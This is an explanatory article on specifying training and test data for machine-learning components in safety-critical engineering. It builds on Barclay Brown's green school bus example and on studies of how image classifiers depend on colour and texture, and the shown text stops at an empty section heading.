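# Data requirements for machine learning in safety-critical engineering, and the green school bus problem

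## What it means to specify data for a learned component

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A learned component is a part made this way within a larger system. Cars, medical imaging systems and mobile robots now contain such parts, usually surrounded by conventional software and hardware. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US National Academies study of the state of knowledge at the end of 2024, defines a safety-critical system as one whose failure can physically harm people, property or the environment. Anyone who builds such a system has to decide early which examples the learned component needs, and how to state that need precisely enough for somebody else to check it.

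### Training and testing a pedestrian detector

*From Failure to Alignment* (2026) describes a small example, an automatic braking system with two parts. The first is a learned pedestrian detector that receives camera images and reports the pedestrians in them, each with a confidence value. The second is a braking controller that uses ordinary rules to apply the brakes when the detector reports a pedestrian closer than a set distance.

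To build the detector, engineers collect images of roads, and people draw a box around each person in them and label it "pedestrian". These labeled images are the training set. The detector is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, and its output is useless at first. A training program repeatedly feeds it an image, compares the output with the human boxes and labels, computes a penalty for the difference, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the penalty. No one programs in facts about pedestrians, such as that they have legs. Anything in the images that helps reduce the penalty can influence the numbers, whether or not it has anything to do with being a pedestrian.

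Good results on the training set prove little, because a large enough function can store the answers. Engineers therefore keep back a test set of marked images that are not used in training. They count how many of the pedestrians in these images the detector finds, and how often it reports one where there is none. These counts estimate how well the detector will work on the road, but the estimate is reliable only to the extent that the test images resemble what the detector will encounter there.

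### Why the written requirement gives out

In conventional safety engineering, engineers list the hazards, judge how likely and how severe each one is, and write safety requirements that bring the risk to a tolerable level. They then divide those requirements among the components until each component has a written functional specification. This process is usually drawn as a V-model, in which the left arm descends from requirements to detailed design and the right arm climbs back up, with tests at each level against the requirement opposite. An inspector can trace any function up to a hazard and across to a test. The braking controller fits this scheme well. Its requirement might be "command full braking within 100 milliseconds of a report of a pedestrian inside the stopping distance", and a reviewer can check the code against it.

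For the detector, the corresponding sentence is "detect pedestrians". Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) tried to make this exact in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper from a working group of aviation, rail and car companies. Their dictionary defined a pedestrian as "a person going on foot", which leaves out anyone in a wheelchair. Writing "person" instead fixes that, but the dictionary then leads from "person" to "human", which also needs a definition. They concede that the wheelchair case arguably shows a wrong specification more than a vague one, and that every definition outside mathematics relies on further words in this way. The problem is particularly serious here because the detector receives only a grid of brightness values, and no one knows how to define a human in those terms. People turn to machine learning for tasks like this, where they can't define what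 they want in terms of the input.

The detector's specification is therefore its data. The National Academies observe that each component in traditional design has a written specification, whereas "the specification for each learning component is a set of training examples". As a result, a system can behave wrongly even though its code is correct, as *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out. If the fault is in the training images, a reviewer could read every line of the training program without finding it.

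A specification made of examples also has gaps, and it is easy to underestimate how large they are. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019), a survey of ways to gather evidence that learned components are safe, mentions a model that accepts greyscale images of 256 by 256 pixels, with 256 possible brightness levels for each pixel. It can receive 256 to the power of 65,536 different images, a number with about 158,000 digits. Nearly all of those images are noise, but there are still more realistic ones than any dataset could hold. According to the National Academies, safety therefore rests on an assumption of smoothness, that is, that an input between two training examples should get an answer between theirs. If the detector finds a woman at 20 metres and at 30, it should also find her at 25. The Academies add that this is hard to ensure with some algorithms.

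### What counts as a data requirement

A data requirement is a checkable statement of the kind and amount of data that must be available to train or test a learned component. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) similarly treats each data requirement as "a testable obligation", including requirements for sources, volume, freshness and quality thresholds. It also cites an interview study by Vogelsang and Borg, who concluded that requirements for systems with learned components must cover training data as well as the model's behaviour.

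"Use the right data" does not meet the definition, because two honest engineers could look through the same folder of images and disagree about whether it complies, with no way to settle the matter. A requirement that can be checked might read: "The test set shall contain at least 2,000 images taken at night in rain, each showing a pedestrian between 10 and 50 metres from the camera; in at least 200 of them the pedestrian shall be using a wheelchair." Anyone with the images and their records can check compliance by counting. The requirement may still be poor, since 2,000 images could be far too few and it does not cover pedestrians carrying umbrellas, but colleagues can identify these flaws and debate them. After an accident, an investigator can also tell whether the team failed to supply data that was required or never required it.

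The National Academies say engineers should specify two things for each learned component: the amount of training data and the "dimensions of variability" that the data must show. To estimate the amount, they suggest an exploratory round in which the team collects some data, trains on growing portions of it and plots accuracy against quantity. This learning curve is often regular enough that the team can extend it to estimate roughly how much data a target accuracy would require. The right target depends on what more data would cost and how well the rest of the system can tolerate errors.

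Choosing the dimensions takes more judgement, because someone has to think of them. The Academies' examples for other vehicles on the road are height, width, speed and colour. Colour causes the problem in the green school bus example, which the systems engineer Barclay Brown used in a 2022 talk. In it, a classifier of military and civilian vehicles is given a school bus painted an unexpected colour.

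### The operational design domain

No team can collect data for every place on Earth, so engineers first narrow the task. They state the conditions for which they design a system, such as places, weather, light and road users. This set of conditions is called the operational design domain, a term from SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary of driving automation. The National Academies give the example of a driving system that operates only on freeways, by day and in good weather. Its developers do not need images of snow at midnight, but the system must have a reliable way to establish that those conditions still hold. If a learned component judges whether there is fog, that component will make mistakes too.

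The training and test sets are supposed to be samples of the domain, just as the respondents to an opinion survey are supposed to be a sample of a population. Delseny and colleagues conclude that if engineers do not fully know the domain, they must restrict the use of the model, and if they do not know how often each condition occurs in it, they cannot demonstrate that a sample represents it.

The statement of the domain also leaves out some things that affect the camera's images. Ashmore and colleagues distinguish environmental effects that are part of normal operation, such as a fly on the lens, from equipment failures, such as a cracked lens. A complete set of data requirements would cover both. New things can also appear within the stated domain, such as a kind of vehicle on a sunny freeway that did not exist when the team collected its images.

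### Test data as requirement, training data as design

In ordinary machine-learning practice, a team gathers images and splits them into a training set and a test set. The two sets resemble each other because they come from the same source, and the test score shows how well the detector does on images from that source. Nobody has stated how those images relate to conditions on the road. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019), a paper from the car-parts maker DENSO, proposes that the developer and customer instead agree on the test set at the beginning of the project. The test set would then act as the requirements specification, and the training set as the design specification.

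The process starts with a description of the environment, including how common each condition is. Each condition then gets its own performance target. Their illustration has two kinds of weather, two times of day and a component that tells pedestrians from vehicles:

| Condition | Share of test data | Pedestrians classified correctly | Vehicles classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, day | 40% | 90% | 80% |
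| Fine, night | 30% | 85% | 85% |
| Rainy, day | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| Rainy, night | 10% | 85% | 85% |

The targets are far too low for a real braking system and only illustrate the format. They differ according to priority, so for a fine day, when many pedestrians are about, they favour detecting pedestrians at the expense of vehicles. The team then collects test images to fill the table. Engineers cannot set the detector's internal numbers by hand, but they can choose the training examples, find the conditions in which the detector performs poorly, and add data for those conditions.

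If pedestrians occur in the same proportions as the images, the four targets for pedestrians average 88 per cent. A component that mistook every pedestrian on a rainy night for a vehicle could still reach that average by classifying about 98 per cent of the other pedestrians correctly. It would then meet a single overall target of 88 per cent, but not the separate targets.

The largest problem that Kuwajima and colleagues acknowledge as unsolved is the completeness of the test set. Four conditions plainly don't cover everything in the real world, and the number of combinations grows quickly as more are added. BDD100K, a public collection of driving images that they cite, records weather, time of day and type of scene. Three kinds of weather, two times of day and six scenes make 36 combinations. Adding clothing, height and posture, with five values each, makes 4,500. At 2,000 images per combination,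 the test set would need nine million images. CV-HAZOP, an existing catalogue of things that can go wrong for computer vision, held 1,469 entries when they wrote, all entered by hand. They suggest that including every entry could serve as a measure of coverage, meaning the share of listed conditions that a data set contains.

Some other gaps have little to do with counting. Roads change after the test set is finished, so a component can meet its specification and still get worse in use. Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can change the component's answer, and an ordinary test set does not measure resistance to them. Kuwajima and colleagues knew of no widely accepted process for designing the training set. One published rule is to enlarge it when errors are few in training and many in testing, but the rule does not specify which images to add.

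Another weakness is that a condition nobody put in the table will also be missing from the test set, so the test won't reveal the omission. As a partial safeguard, the National Academies suggest having several teams write the requirements independently and comparing the results, since good agreement is a sign that the requirements are valid. This is a sensible check, but teams from the same industry may well forget the same things.

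### Relevant, complete, balanced, accurate

Engineers commonly group data requirements under four headings, which Ashmore and colleagues set out in 2019. One is relevance, which means the data should match the behaviour wanted where the system will be used. A data set of German road signs is not relevant to a car that will drive in the United Kingdom, however large and carefully labelled it is. Such a mismatch can be much harder to see. The National Academies mention studies in which models trained on images from particular MRI scanners lost accuracy on images from other scanners.

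Data are complete when they contain suitable combinations of features across the whole range of inputs. Ashmore and colleagues give the example of an incomplete set of animal pictures in which the kind of animal correlates with the background. The National Academies describe a real system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow as evidence of a bear. This correlation is spurious because snow accompanied bears in the training set but does not make an animal a bear. The set lacked bears on grass and dogs in snow, so adding more pictures of bears in snow would not have helped.

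Balance concerns the proportions within the data set itself. If nearly everyone in it is between 20 and 40 years old, as can happen when volunteers supply the data, the data set is unbalanced for a product that people of all ages will use. Anyone can find this imbalance by counting the people in each age group. Ashmore and colleagues list both the effect of imbalance on the component and ways to correct for it as open problems.

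Accuracy, the remaining property, covers faults of measurement and labelling. Two people labelling images will eventually disagree about whether a person walking astride a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist, and the training program will treat both labels as correct. A requirement for 10,000 pedestrians therefore means little without a rule for labelling such cases. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) argues that data requirements tend to deal with size, balance and completeness and often overlook the labels.

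Some of these headings are easier to turn into checkable statements than others. An engineer can count the members of each class, and can have a second person label a sample of the images and compare the results. For completeness, Ashmore and colleagues found no general way to measure how much of the operational domain a data set covers. In practice, engineers check the data against a list of operating conditions instead, but this doesn't show whether the list matches the world. Six years later, the National Academies still put the need for better tools for specifying data requirements first among their research gaps.

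### Data that somebody collected for another reason

Specifying data presupposes that someone decides what to collect. According to the National Academies, the dominant method in machine learning assumes that the data already exist, while safety engineering has to set requirements for their collection and quality. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University who sat on the study committee, said at a webinar about the study that it is a current problem that training data often arise "as a side effect of ordinary business processes", far from the setting in which the system will work (Frueh, 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*). This is his judgement, and Frueh gives no figures for how common the practice is. For example, a university hospital makes scans to treat its own patients, and a model trained on them may then be used at a hospital that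 serves military veterans or a rural district, where the mix of patients is different.

Dietterich's remedy is to collect data that aims to cover the actual environment, including variations in weather and light. The National Academies do not expect this to be enough. The best image classifier they cite is 97.0 per cent accurate on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test, while a common baseline for a safety-critical system is one error in a billion. These error rates differ by a factor of 30 million, although the comparison is loose because the first is for a component that classifies photographs and the second is for a whole system. The Academies conclude that existing machine-learning methods cannot close such a gap alone, and that engineers must design the rest of the system to catch the component's mistakes, for instance by adding radar that still works when the camera fails to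 recognise an object.

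## The green school bus: a military-vehicle classifier meets a case its data left out

Barclay Brown presented the green school bus problem on 22 September 2022, at a workshop at the Stevens Institute of Technology in Hoboken, New Jersey. He was then associate director of AI research at Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft systems. The workshop was sponsored by a US Army armaments centre and the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC), a university centre that works for the Department of Defense, according to SERC's *AI4SE 2022 Report* (2025). The audience was therefore probably familiar with products like military-vehicle classifiers. The report dates the workshop to 20 and 21 September, but the programme, SERC's *AI4SE & SE4AI Workshop 2022* (2022), lists Brown's talk on the 22nd.

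### The bus from Greenville High School

Brown's slides, *Data Requirements and the Green School Bus Problem* (2022), describe an image classifier that engineers have trained to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. The military pictures show a tank, a Humvee and two other army vehicles, and the civilian pictures show a bus and a sport utility vehicle. Then a green bus appears, marked "Greenville High School" and "Fighting Toads".

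Brown asks the audience how the classifier will identify the green school bus and offers six answers: a school bus, a tank, an Aston Martin DB9, a military truck, "sort of like a school bus, but a color never seen before", and image not recognised. The slides don't mark any answer as correct. On the next slide, he imagines a headline in which an autonomous identification system "misidentifies school bus as enemy troop transport" and asks who is at fault. The choices are "someone else (not me)", the systems engineer, the data scientist, the machine-learning developer, the tester and the program manager.

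This is one engineer's teaching example, and the slides include no experiment with it. Brown also included a section on it in his book, *Engineering Intelligent Systems* (2022), which came out within weeks of the talk. Nobody else seems to have adopted the phrase, since searches of the web and of research preprints found no other use.

In the abstract, which SERC published as *Data Requirements and the Green School Bus Problem* (2022), Brown writes that failures that look mysterious and frightening often come from fairly simple problems in the training data. In a quiz at the start of the talk, he asks what training data most resembles in ordinary software, and his answer is source code. On that view, the green bus exposes a bug in the training data that someone could have found by looking through the pictures, as a programmer might find a bug by reading code.

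### An older story about tanks

Brown's example resembles a story that people have told for more than thirty years about neural networks, the learned functions behind most image classifiers. In the usual version, the US Army trains a network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network does perfectly on photographs that the researchers kept back for testing, but no better than chance on new ones. Eventually somebody notices that the photographer took the tank pictures on cloudy days and the empty ones on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather instead of the tanks.

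The tank story probably never happened. Gwern (2011), in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected versions of it and found that they differ in almost every detail. The tanks are American, Soviet or plywood, and they are photographed under clouds in some versions and in sunshine in others. In one version, the photographs differ because a laboratory developed two rolls of film differently, not because of the weather. The citations lead back no further than a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who called the story a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus dropped that word when he retold the story in a book the same year. A separate search, in the online discussion *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, also found nothing earlier than the 1992 article.

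Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall did work on recognising tanks in aerial photographs at Philco-Ford in the early 1960s. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, and Gwern found no mention of a failure in that recollection or in the pair's 1964 paper. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote in 2013 that, after a talk on tank detection about half a century earlier, he had suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Gwern's theory is that people came to repeat Fredkin's suggestion as fact. Fredkin did not name the speaker, so the link to Kanal and Randall is a plausible inference.

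The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, nevertheless lists the story as Incident 293. *Report 422*, attached to that entry, is Gwern's essay.

Brown's bus is openly hypothetical, unlike the tank story, but neither shows how often this kind of failure happens. Gwern thinks the tank story makes it seem more common and more total than it is. He cites a 2011 comparison by Torralba and Efros in which a car classifier trained on one public image collection fell from 57 per cent accuracy to 36 per cent on another, a serious loss that still left it far from useless. Some current military data does have the conditions for such a failure. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of systematic errors in image classification, uses three sets of military-vehicle pictures, whose surroundings vary less than those in its pictures of dog breeds. One of the sets, which includes civilian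 vehicles, comes from videos made at only two sites, in France and Norway, so a classifier trained on it could learn the site along with the vehicle.

### Three faults behind one wrong answer

The headline about the school bus could have three different faults behind it, and each needs its own repair.

One problem is that the data contain a bus and a good deal of green, but no green school bus. Engineers call such an input out-of-distribution, meaning that it differs from the data used to train the component. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, an essay on automated vehicles, explains the term and warns that companies too often use the phrase "edge case" to deflect an embarrassing news story, a warning that suits Brown's headline. The absence of green buses means that the classifier had no direct guidance on this vehicle, but it does not explain why the classifier would answer "military".

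If nearly every green vehicle in the training set is military, the classifier can easily reduce its training penalty by relying on green. The link between green paint and military vehicles is then a spurious correlation, like the snow in the pictures of bears. A purple school bus is also absent from the data, but the classifier would probably not mistake it for a military vehicle, because nothing in the pictures connects purple with the army.

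The remaining fault is in the design of the output. An ordinary classifier divides 100 per cent of its confidence among a fixed list of labels, whatever the picture shows. If the labels are kinds of vehicle, such as "school bus" and "tank", it cannot output "sort of like a school bus, but a color never seen before", which is roughly what a person would say. It also cannot output "image not recognised" unless its designers have provided for that.

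### A classifier with two features

A naive Bayes classifier is simple enough to work through by hand. For each label, it finds the share of training pictures with that label that had each feature of the new picture, and multiplies these shares. It then compares the products for the different labels. The method is called "naive" because the multiplication is correct only if the features are independent of each other within each label.

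Suppose that half the training pictures are military and half civilian, and that the classifier uses two features. The percentages are invented.

| Feature | Share of military pictures | Share of civilian pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle is green | 95% | 1% |
| Vehicle has a row of side windows | 2% | 30% |

The green bus has both features. The product for "military" is 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019, and for "civilian" it is 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003. The probability of "military" is therefore 0.019 / (0.019 + 0.003), or 86 per cent. The windows correctly favour "civilian" by 15 to 1, but the paint favours "military" by 95 to 1.

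Whether or not a vehicle has windows, this classifier labels it military if it is green and civilian if it is not. That rule is right for 95 per cent of the military pictures and 99 per cent of the civilian ones, so the classifier would score 97 per cent on a test set from the same source. It would mislabel any sand-coloured tank as civilian, with 93 per cent confidence.

A larger data set with the same percentages still gives a probability of 86 per cent. Adding photographs of green buses, the missing case, lowers it slowly. If there are 1,000 civilian pictures and the two labels are kept equally likely, one such photograph lowers the probability to 85 per cent, and it takes fifty to reach an even chance.

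Suppose instead that the team collects green cars, vans and tractors, but no green buses, until 10 per cent of the civilian pictures are green, with side windows still at 30 per cent. The product for "civilian" rises to 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03, which exceeds the 0.019 for "military", and the classifier gives the green bus a 61 per cent probability of being civilian. "Civilian" becomes the more probable class once about 6.3 per cent of the civilian pictures are green.

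A program could instead repaint the vehicle in every training picture in a random colour. Green would then be equally common under both labels, so the classifier would rely only on the windows and give the green bus a probability of 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.02), or 94 per cent, of being civilian. It would give a green troop carrier with side windows the same probability. The two vehicles are the same input to this classifier, so no amount of data would let it tell them apart without another feature, such as the lettering on the side.

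| Training pictures | Green vehicle with side windows | Accuracy on pictures like the original ones |
|---|---|---|
| As first collected | 86% military | 97% |
| 10% of civilian vehicles green | 61% civilian | 96% |
| Colours randomised | 94% civilian | 64% |

The drop to 64 per cent is easy to overlook if one considers only the bus. Without colour, the classifier can use only windows, so it labels every vehicle without them military, including 70 per cent of civilian vehicles. A real image model has many more features to use, so the drop should be much smaller, but removing a misleading cue still helps only if the component has something better to use. Neural networks also may not combine colour and shape by simple multiplication, so experiments are needed to find out how they treat oddly coloured objects.

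The designers can partly address the limits of the fixed list of labels, without new pictures, by adding a rule that sends any answer below 90 per cent confidence to a person. In the classifier as first trained, only green vehicles with side windows fall below that threshold, and they make up about 1 per cent of the pictures. But the rule doesn't catch a green garden shed, which the classifier labels military with 99 per cent confidence because it has no row of side windows. The confidence figure reflects only how well one label fits compared with the other, so it can be very high when neither fits.

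### Brown's four kinds of data requirement

Brown proposes data requirements as a new class of requirement, alongside reliability, maintainability and the other "-ilities" that systems engineers already specify. He divides data requirements into diversity, augmentation, distribution and synthesis.

Diversity is the variety in the data. Ideally, Brown writes, the data should "include every variation" that the system might encounter in use, and he lists colours, lighting, angles and backgrounds. This is because a learned component does not generalise as people do, whereas a child can manage with very few examples. To check for diversity, he recommends descriptive statistics: frequency tables, averages, box plots and limits on what is reasonable. His example is a table of nearly 21,000 membership records, one of which shows a membership of more than 110 years. A frequency table reveals a mistake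 like that at once. But photographs do not come with vehicle colours recorded, so a frequency table would reveal the shortage of green civilian vehicles only if somebody had recorded the colour of every vehicle.

Augmentation means making more training examples by altering existing ones. For the bus, Brown suggests adding copies in green, orange, purple and pink to produce what he calls "color-blindness", so that colour does not affect how the component classifies the bus. Alterations have to suit the subject. Brown would accept upside-down cats, but probably not upside-down trucks and certainly not upside-down ships. Cutting up complete images can simulate partly hidden vehicles. Altering colour is already common in image classification, and Gwern gives it as one reason a modern network would be unlikely to repeat the tank story. But the usual adjustment Gwern describes makes a picture slightly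 redder, greener or bluer, which does not turn a yellow bus green. Full recolouring needs a program that can pick out the vehicle, because tinting the whole picture would turn the road green as well.

Distribution concerns how many examples there are of each kind, and here Brown uses photographs of hospital staff. He assumes that there are three nurses for every doctor, that 93 per cent of nurses are women and that half of doctors are. A system that answered "female nurse" to every photograph would then be right 70 per cent of the time. By the same figures, a system that called every woman a nurse and every man a doctor would be right 82 per cent of the time, and wrong about every male nurse and every female doctor. (Brown puts the chance that a randomly chosen woman is a nurse at 84 per cent, and that a randomly chosen man is a doctor at 72. His inputs actually give 85 and 70, which makes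 no difference to the argument.)

Brown proposes balancing the sexes 50/50 in the training set, which he describes as using "an unreal world to counter bias". This makes sex less useful as a cue, just as random repainting does with colour. He also wants accuracy measured separately for each class, which would immediately expose both of these bad systems.

Training on unrealistic proportions can, however, skew a classifier's probabilities. The two-feature classifier learned from equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles. If nine out of ten vehicles where it works are civilian, and its designers correct for that, the original classifier gives the green bus a 59 per cent probability of being civilian, with no change to its training pictures. The best proportions for learning what a vehicle looks like can be wrong for estimating how common it is, so a requirement on distribution should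 specify both the proportions in the training data and those expected in use.

Synthesis means having a computer generate examples from scratch. Brown points to Laurence Moroney's set of computer-generated pictures of horses and humans. He would judge synthetic data by whether adding it improves accuracy, and would keep it out of the test set because nobody needs to know whether a system can recognise synthetic images. That is a sound general rule, but if the team has no photograph of a green bus, it cannot test the case that prompted the synthesis. The team could paint a real bus green, or report the results on synthetic pictures separately from the main score.

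### Whether anyone has to think of the green bus

Nobody could meet or verify a literal requirement for "every variation". Brown qualifies it with "ideally", and his remarks about upside-down trucks show that he expects engineers to leave some cases out. The harder problem is whether they could have included the green bus without having imagined it.

One possible requirement is "The training set shall contain at least 200 pictures of green school buses". Another is "Under each label, each of ten listed colours shall account for between 8 and 12 per cent of the vehicles". An inspector can check either by counting. To write the first, someone has to think of green school buses, but the second only requires thinking of colour, and it also covers green ambulances and sand-coloured tanks. With ten colours and twenty kinds of vehicle, listing every combination would take 200 entries, while listing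 the colours and kinds separately takes thirty.

So requiring colour to vary independently of the label is enough if the component can apply what it learns from green vans to green buses. The naive Bayes classifier does this by construction. The team would have to test whether a neural network does, for example by training it on green vans and yellow buses and testing it on green buses.

Somebody still has to think of colour, which is easy after hearing about the bus, but the next omission might be mud, a tarpaulin or a flag. The University of York's *The importance of intent* suggests looking for omissions more systematically by asking what a requirement is for. In its example, a system decides whether an aircraft is on the ground, and thinking about the purpose leads engineers to a list of important weather conditions and equipment failures. They then ask how the training data represent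 each case and how their verification covers it. The purpose of separating military from civilian vehicles is presumably to keep civilians from harm, so an engineer who starts there would ask which civilian vehicles could look military, and would soon think of green ones. Starting from the purpose is better than listing cases with no guide, though it doesn't guarantee a complete list.

### When colour is fair evidence

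Colour should sometimes count when classifying a vehicle, but a requirement that colour be independent of the label assumes that it should not. US guidance recommends a standard yellow for school buses, and the World Economic Forum's *This US city put an algorithm in charge of its school bus* (2019) describes them as "iconic" and "instantly recognizable". People chose that colour to make the buses noticeable, while armies paint vehicles green to hide them among vegetation. These links between colour and vehicle type exist outside the photographs, unlike the link between tanks and cloudy weather.

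Whether a component should use a link such as the one between a vehicle's colour and its type depends on how reliably the link holds where the system will work, and on what happens when it fails. A program that estimates the number of school buses in a city from photographs can use yellow as evidence, since a few errors hardly matter. But green is poor evidence for identifying enemy transports, because vehicles are easy to repaint and a mistake could kill the children on a school bus.

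The absence of a strong cue also counts as evidence. Suppose that 99 per cent of the school buses in a training set are yellow, as are 2 per cent of the other vehicles. For a naive Bayes classifier, yellow is then evidence for a school bus by about 50 to 1, and any other colour is evidence against one by 98 to 1. Repainting some of the buses makes other colours count much less against a school bus, with little loss in the value of yellow as a cue. If only 80 per cent of the training buses are yellow, yellow still favours a school bus by 40 to 1, while another colour counts against it by only about 5 to 1.

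A requirement can therefore allow colour some influence but limit it, for example: "When only the colour of a civilian vehicle in a picture changes, the answer shall change to 'military' in no more than one test picture in 1,000." A tester can check this by recolouring the civilian vehicles in the test set.

### Who should write the requirement

In the abstract that SERC published, Brown argues that the systems engineer should specify the data, because the systems engineer knows more than the machine-learning developer or the data scientist about the whole system and the environment it will operate in.

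The example gives him some support. Whether green paint is acceptable evidence depends on whether the classifier's answer goes to a weapon or to a traffic survey, and the classifier's developer may not know which. Sending doubtful pictures to a person works only if someone has time to look at them, which also depends on the system.

But it takes knowledge of machine learning to foresee that a model will learn to rely on the paint, and Brown plainly doesn't assume that his audience has it. In part of the talk, he shows them pictures labelled elm, maple, pine and oak, then asks them to classify new ones so that they can experience the kind of task a model faces. Perhaps only someone who lives in Greenville, rather than an expert in either field, would know that a school there owns a green bus. Brown also has a stake in the answer, since he was a systems engineer speaking to systems engineers.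 The title page of a later talk, *Survey of LLM Applications for Systems Engineering*, lists him as chair of the AI working group of INCOSE, their international society. His slides don't compare projects that assigned the task to different people.

His claim is convincing when it comes to stating what must vary and which errors are intolerable, but weaker when it comes to choosing a method. A systems engineer can require that a change of paint must not cause a civilian vehicle to be classified as military. The developer then has to decide whether to collect pictures of green vans, repaint the vehicles in existing pictures or add a label. If the developer finds that random repainting would cause 70 per cent of civilian vehicles to be classified as military, as it did with two features, the developer has to tell the systems engineer, who then has to rewrite the requirement.

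## How image models treat familiar objects that look unusual

The two-feature classifier uses invented percentages, so its mislabeling of the green bus can't show what a real network would do. Researchers have tested real networks on school buses several times because "school bus" is one of the 1,000 labels in ImageNet, whose roughly 1.3 million training photographs were used to train many of the image classifiers of the 2010s. These tests show what the label "school bus" depended on, although none of them involved choosing between "military" and "civilian".

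### Yellow stripes without a bus

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for pictures that mean nothing to a person but get a confident label from AlexNet, an early ImageNet network. Their program generated abstract patterns, altered them at random, and kept an altered pattern whenever it raised the network's confidence in one of the labels. After 5,000 rounds, the median confidence for the best patterns was 88 per cent, similar to the figure for real photographs. AlexNet labelled one well-known pattern of yellow and black stripes "school bus".

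"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" argues that a network will assign a pattern to a class if the pattern has the features that set that class apart from the others. Red stitching on a white background is enough for "baseball". In training, the penalty falls when the network separates school buses from the other 999 labels, and yellow with black lines separates them very well, with or without wheels.

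A deliberate search like this finds pictures that a camera is unlikely to capture. *Colorful Image Colorization* (2016) gives a more ordinary example. Its program for adding colour to black-and-white photographs often coloured minibuses yellow. An image classifier then labelled them "school bus", a mistake it had not made with the original colours.

### A school bus in the wrong colour

Brown's example depends on the reverse case, a school bus that is not yellow, and one published experiment comes close to it. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wagner, Köhler and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to display the parts of a picture that a network's answer is based on. For VGG16, another ImageNet network, yellow dominated the displays for school buses, while those for minivans consisted mainly of edges.

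To check this, they exchanged the red, green and blue values in the test pictures in two ways. One exchange turns yellow into purple, and the other turns it blue-green. VGG16 had labelled 42 school buses correctly. It still labelled four of them correctly after one exchange and three after the other.

| Class | Pictures correct before | Share that keep the label (average of both exchanges) |
|---|---|---|
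| Orange (the fruit) | 35 | 1% |
| School bus | 42 | 8% |
| Minivan | 21 | 83% |
| Tractor | 37 | 96% |
| Pickup truck | 28 | 96% |
| Zebra | 47 | 100% |

Swapping the red, green and blue values recolours the whole picture, including the sky and the road, so strange surroundings could explain some of the loss. Zebras and white or silver minivans don't help rule this out, because the swap leaves black, white and grey unchanged. Tractors are a better comparison, since manufacturers paint them red, green, blue and yellow. Their surroundings became just as strange, and nearly all of them kept their label.

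VGG16 depended on colour to recognise school buses but not tractors. It was presumably trained on tractors in many colours and school buses in only one, so more varied colours in the training images might make a network less reliant on colour. However, the difference may instead arise because tractors have a more distinctive shape.

The comparison is less encouraging about whether green vans can substitute for green buses. The same network coped with recoloured pickups and minivans, but that ability did not carry over to school buses. Each kind of vehicle had its own label, so nothing in the training required the ability to transfer. In a classifier with only two labels, green vans and green buses are both "civilian", so the learning might transfer better.

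Wagner and colleagues report how many buses lost their label, but not which labels replaced it. The replacement labels matter for Brown's classifier because "minibus" counts as a mistake on ImageNet but still describes a civilian vehicle. Searches found no published study that repaints the bus and leaves the rest of the photograph unchanged, and none that trains a network on repainted buses and measures how much accuracy it regains.

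### Missing colour and misleading colour

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports that people and four ImageNet networks recognised nearly all the objects in greyscale pictures with a white background. This seems to show that colour hardly matters, but the experiment used only objects that all four networks already classified correctly in colour, so their accuracy was somewhat higher than it would be for photographs in general.

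A greyscale picture only lacks colour, while a blue-green school bus has a colour that makes the right answer seem less likely. *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition* (2020) compares greyscale and wrongly coloured pictures, using a network that processes only very small patches of a picture. Its accuracy fell on greyscale pictures and consistently fell further on wrongly coloured ones, by amounts that varied between picture collections.

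Misleading colours also make people less accurate, but by much less than they do networks. *Seeing eye-to-eye?* (2020) compared 63 people with three networks. Laying a primary colour over the pictures lowered the people's median accuracy from 86 to 81 per cent and the networks' from 76 to 38 per cent. The networks' drop was not statistically significant, but a test on only three networks was very unlikely to produce a significant result.

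### Cats with elephant skin

Geirhos and colleagues ran their greyscale test as a preliminary to their main experiment, which tested whether networks recognise objects by shape or by surface texture. The main experiment used pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People and networks assigned each picture to one of 16 categories. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96 per cent of the time. ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, chose it 22 per cent of the time, and the other three networks ranged from 17 to 43 per cent.

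Most of these networks usually classified a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. A bus in camouflage paint presents a similar conflict because it has the shape of a civilian vehicle and the surface of a military one.

They then tried to change this preference with different training data. They redrew every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which kept the objects' outlines but made their surface texture useless for identifying them. A ResNet-50 trained only on these pictures chose the shape 81 per cent of the time. This is the closest thing to a published test of Brown's remedy, although the redrawing changes texture as well as colour.

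The network trained only on redrawn pictures was less accurate on ordinary photographs. It was right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the usual ResNet-50. Training on both kinds of picture and finishing on ordinary ones raised accuracy to just under 77 per cent. A real network can therefore avoid the large loss of accuracy that random repainting caused in the two-feature classifier, if engineers keep the ordinary pictures in the training set alongside the altered ones.

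### A school bus on its side

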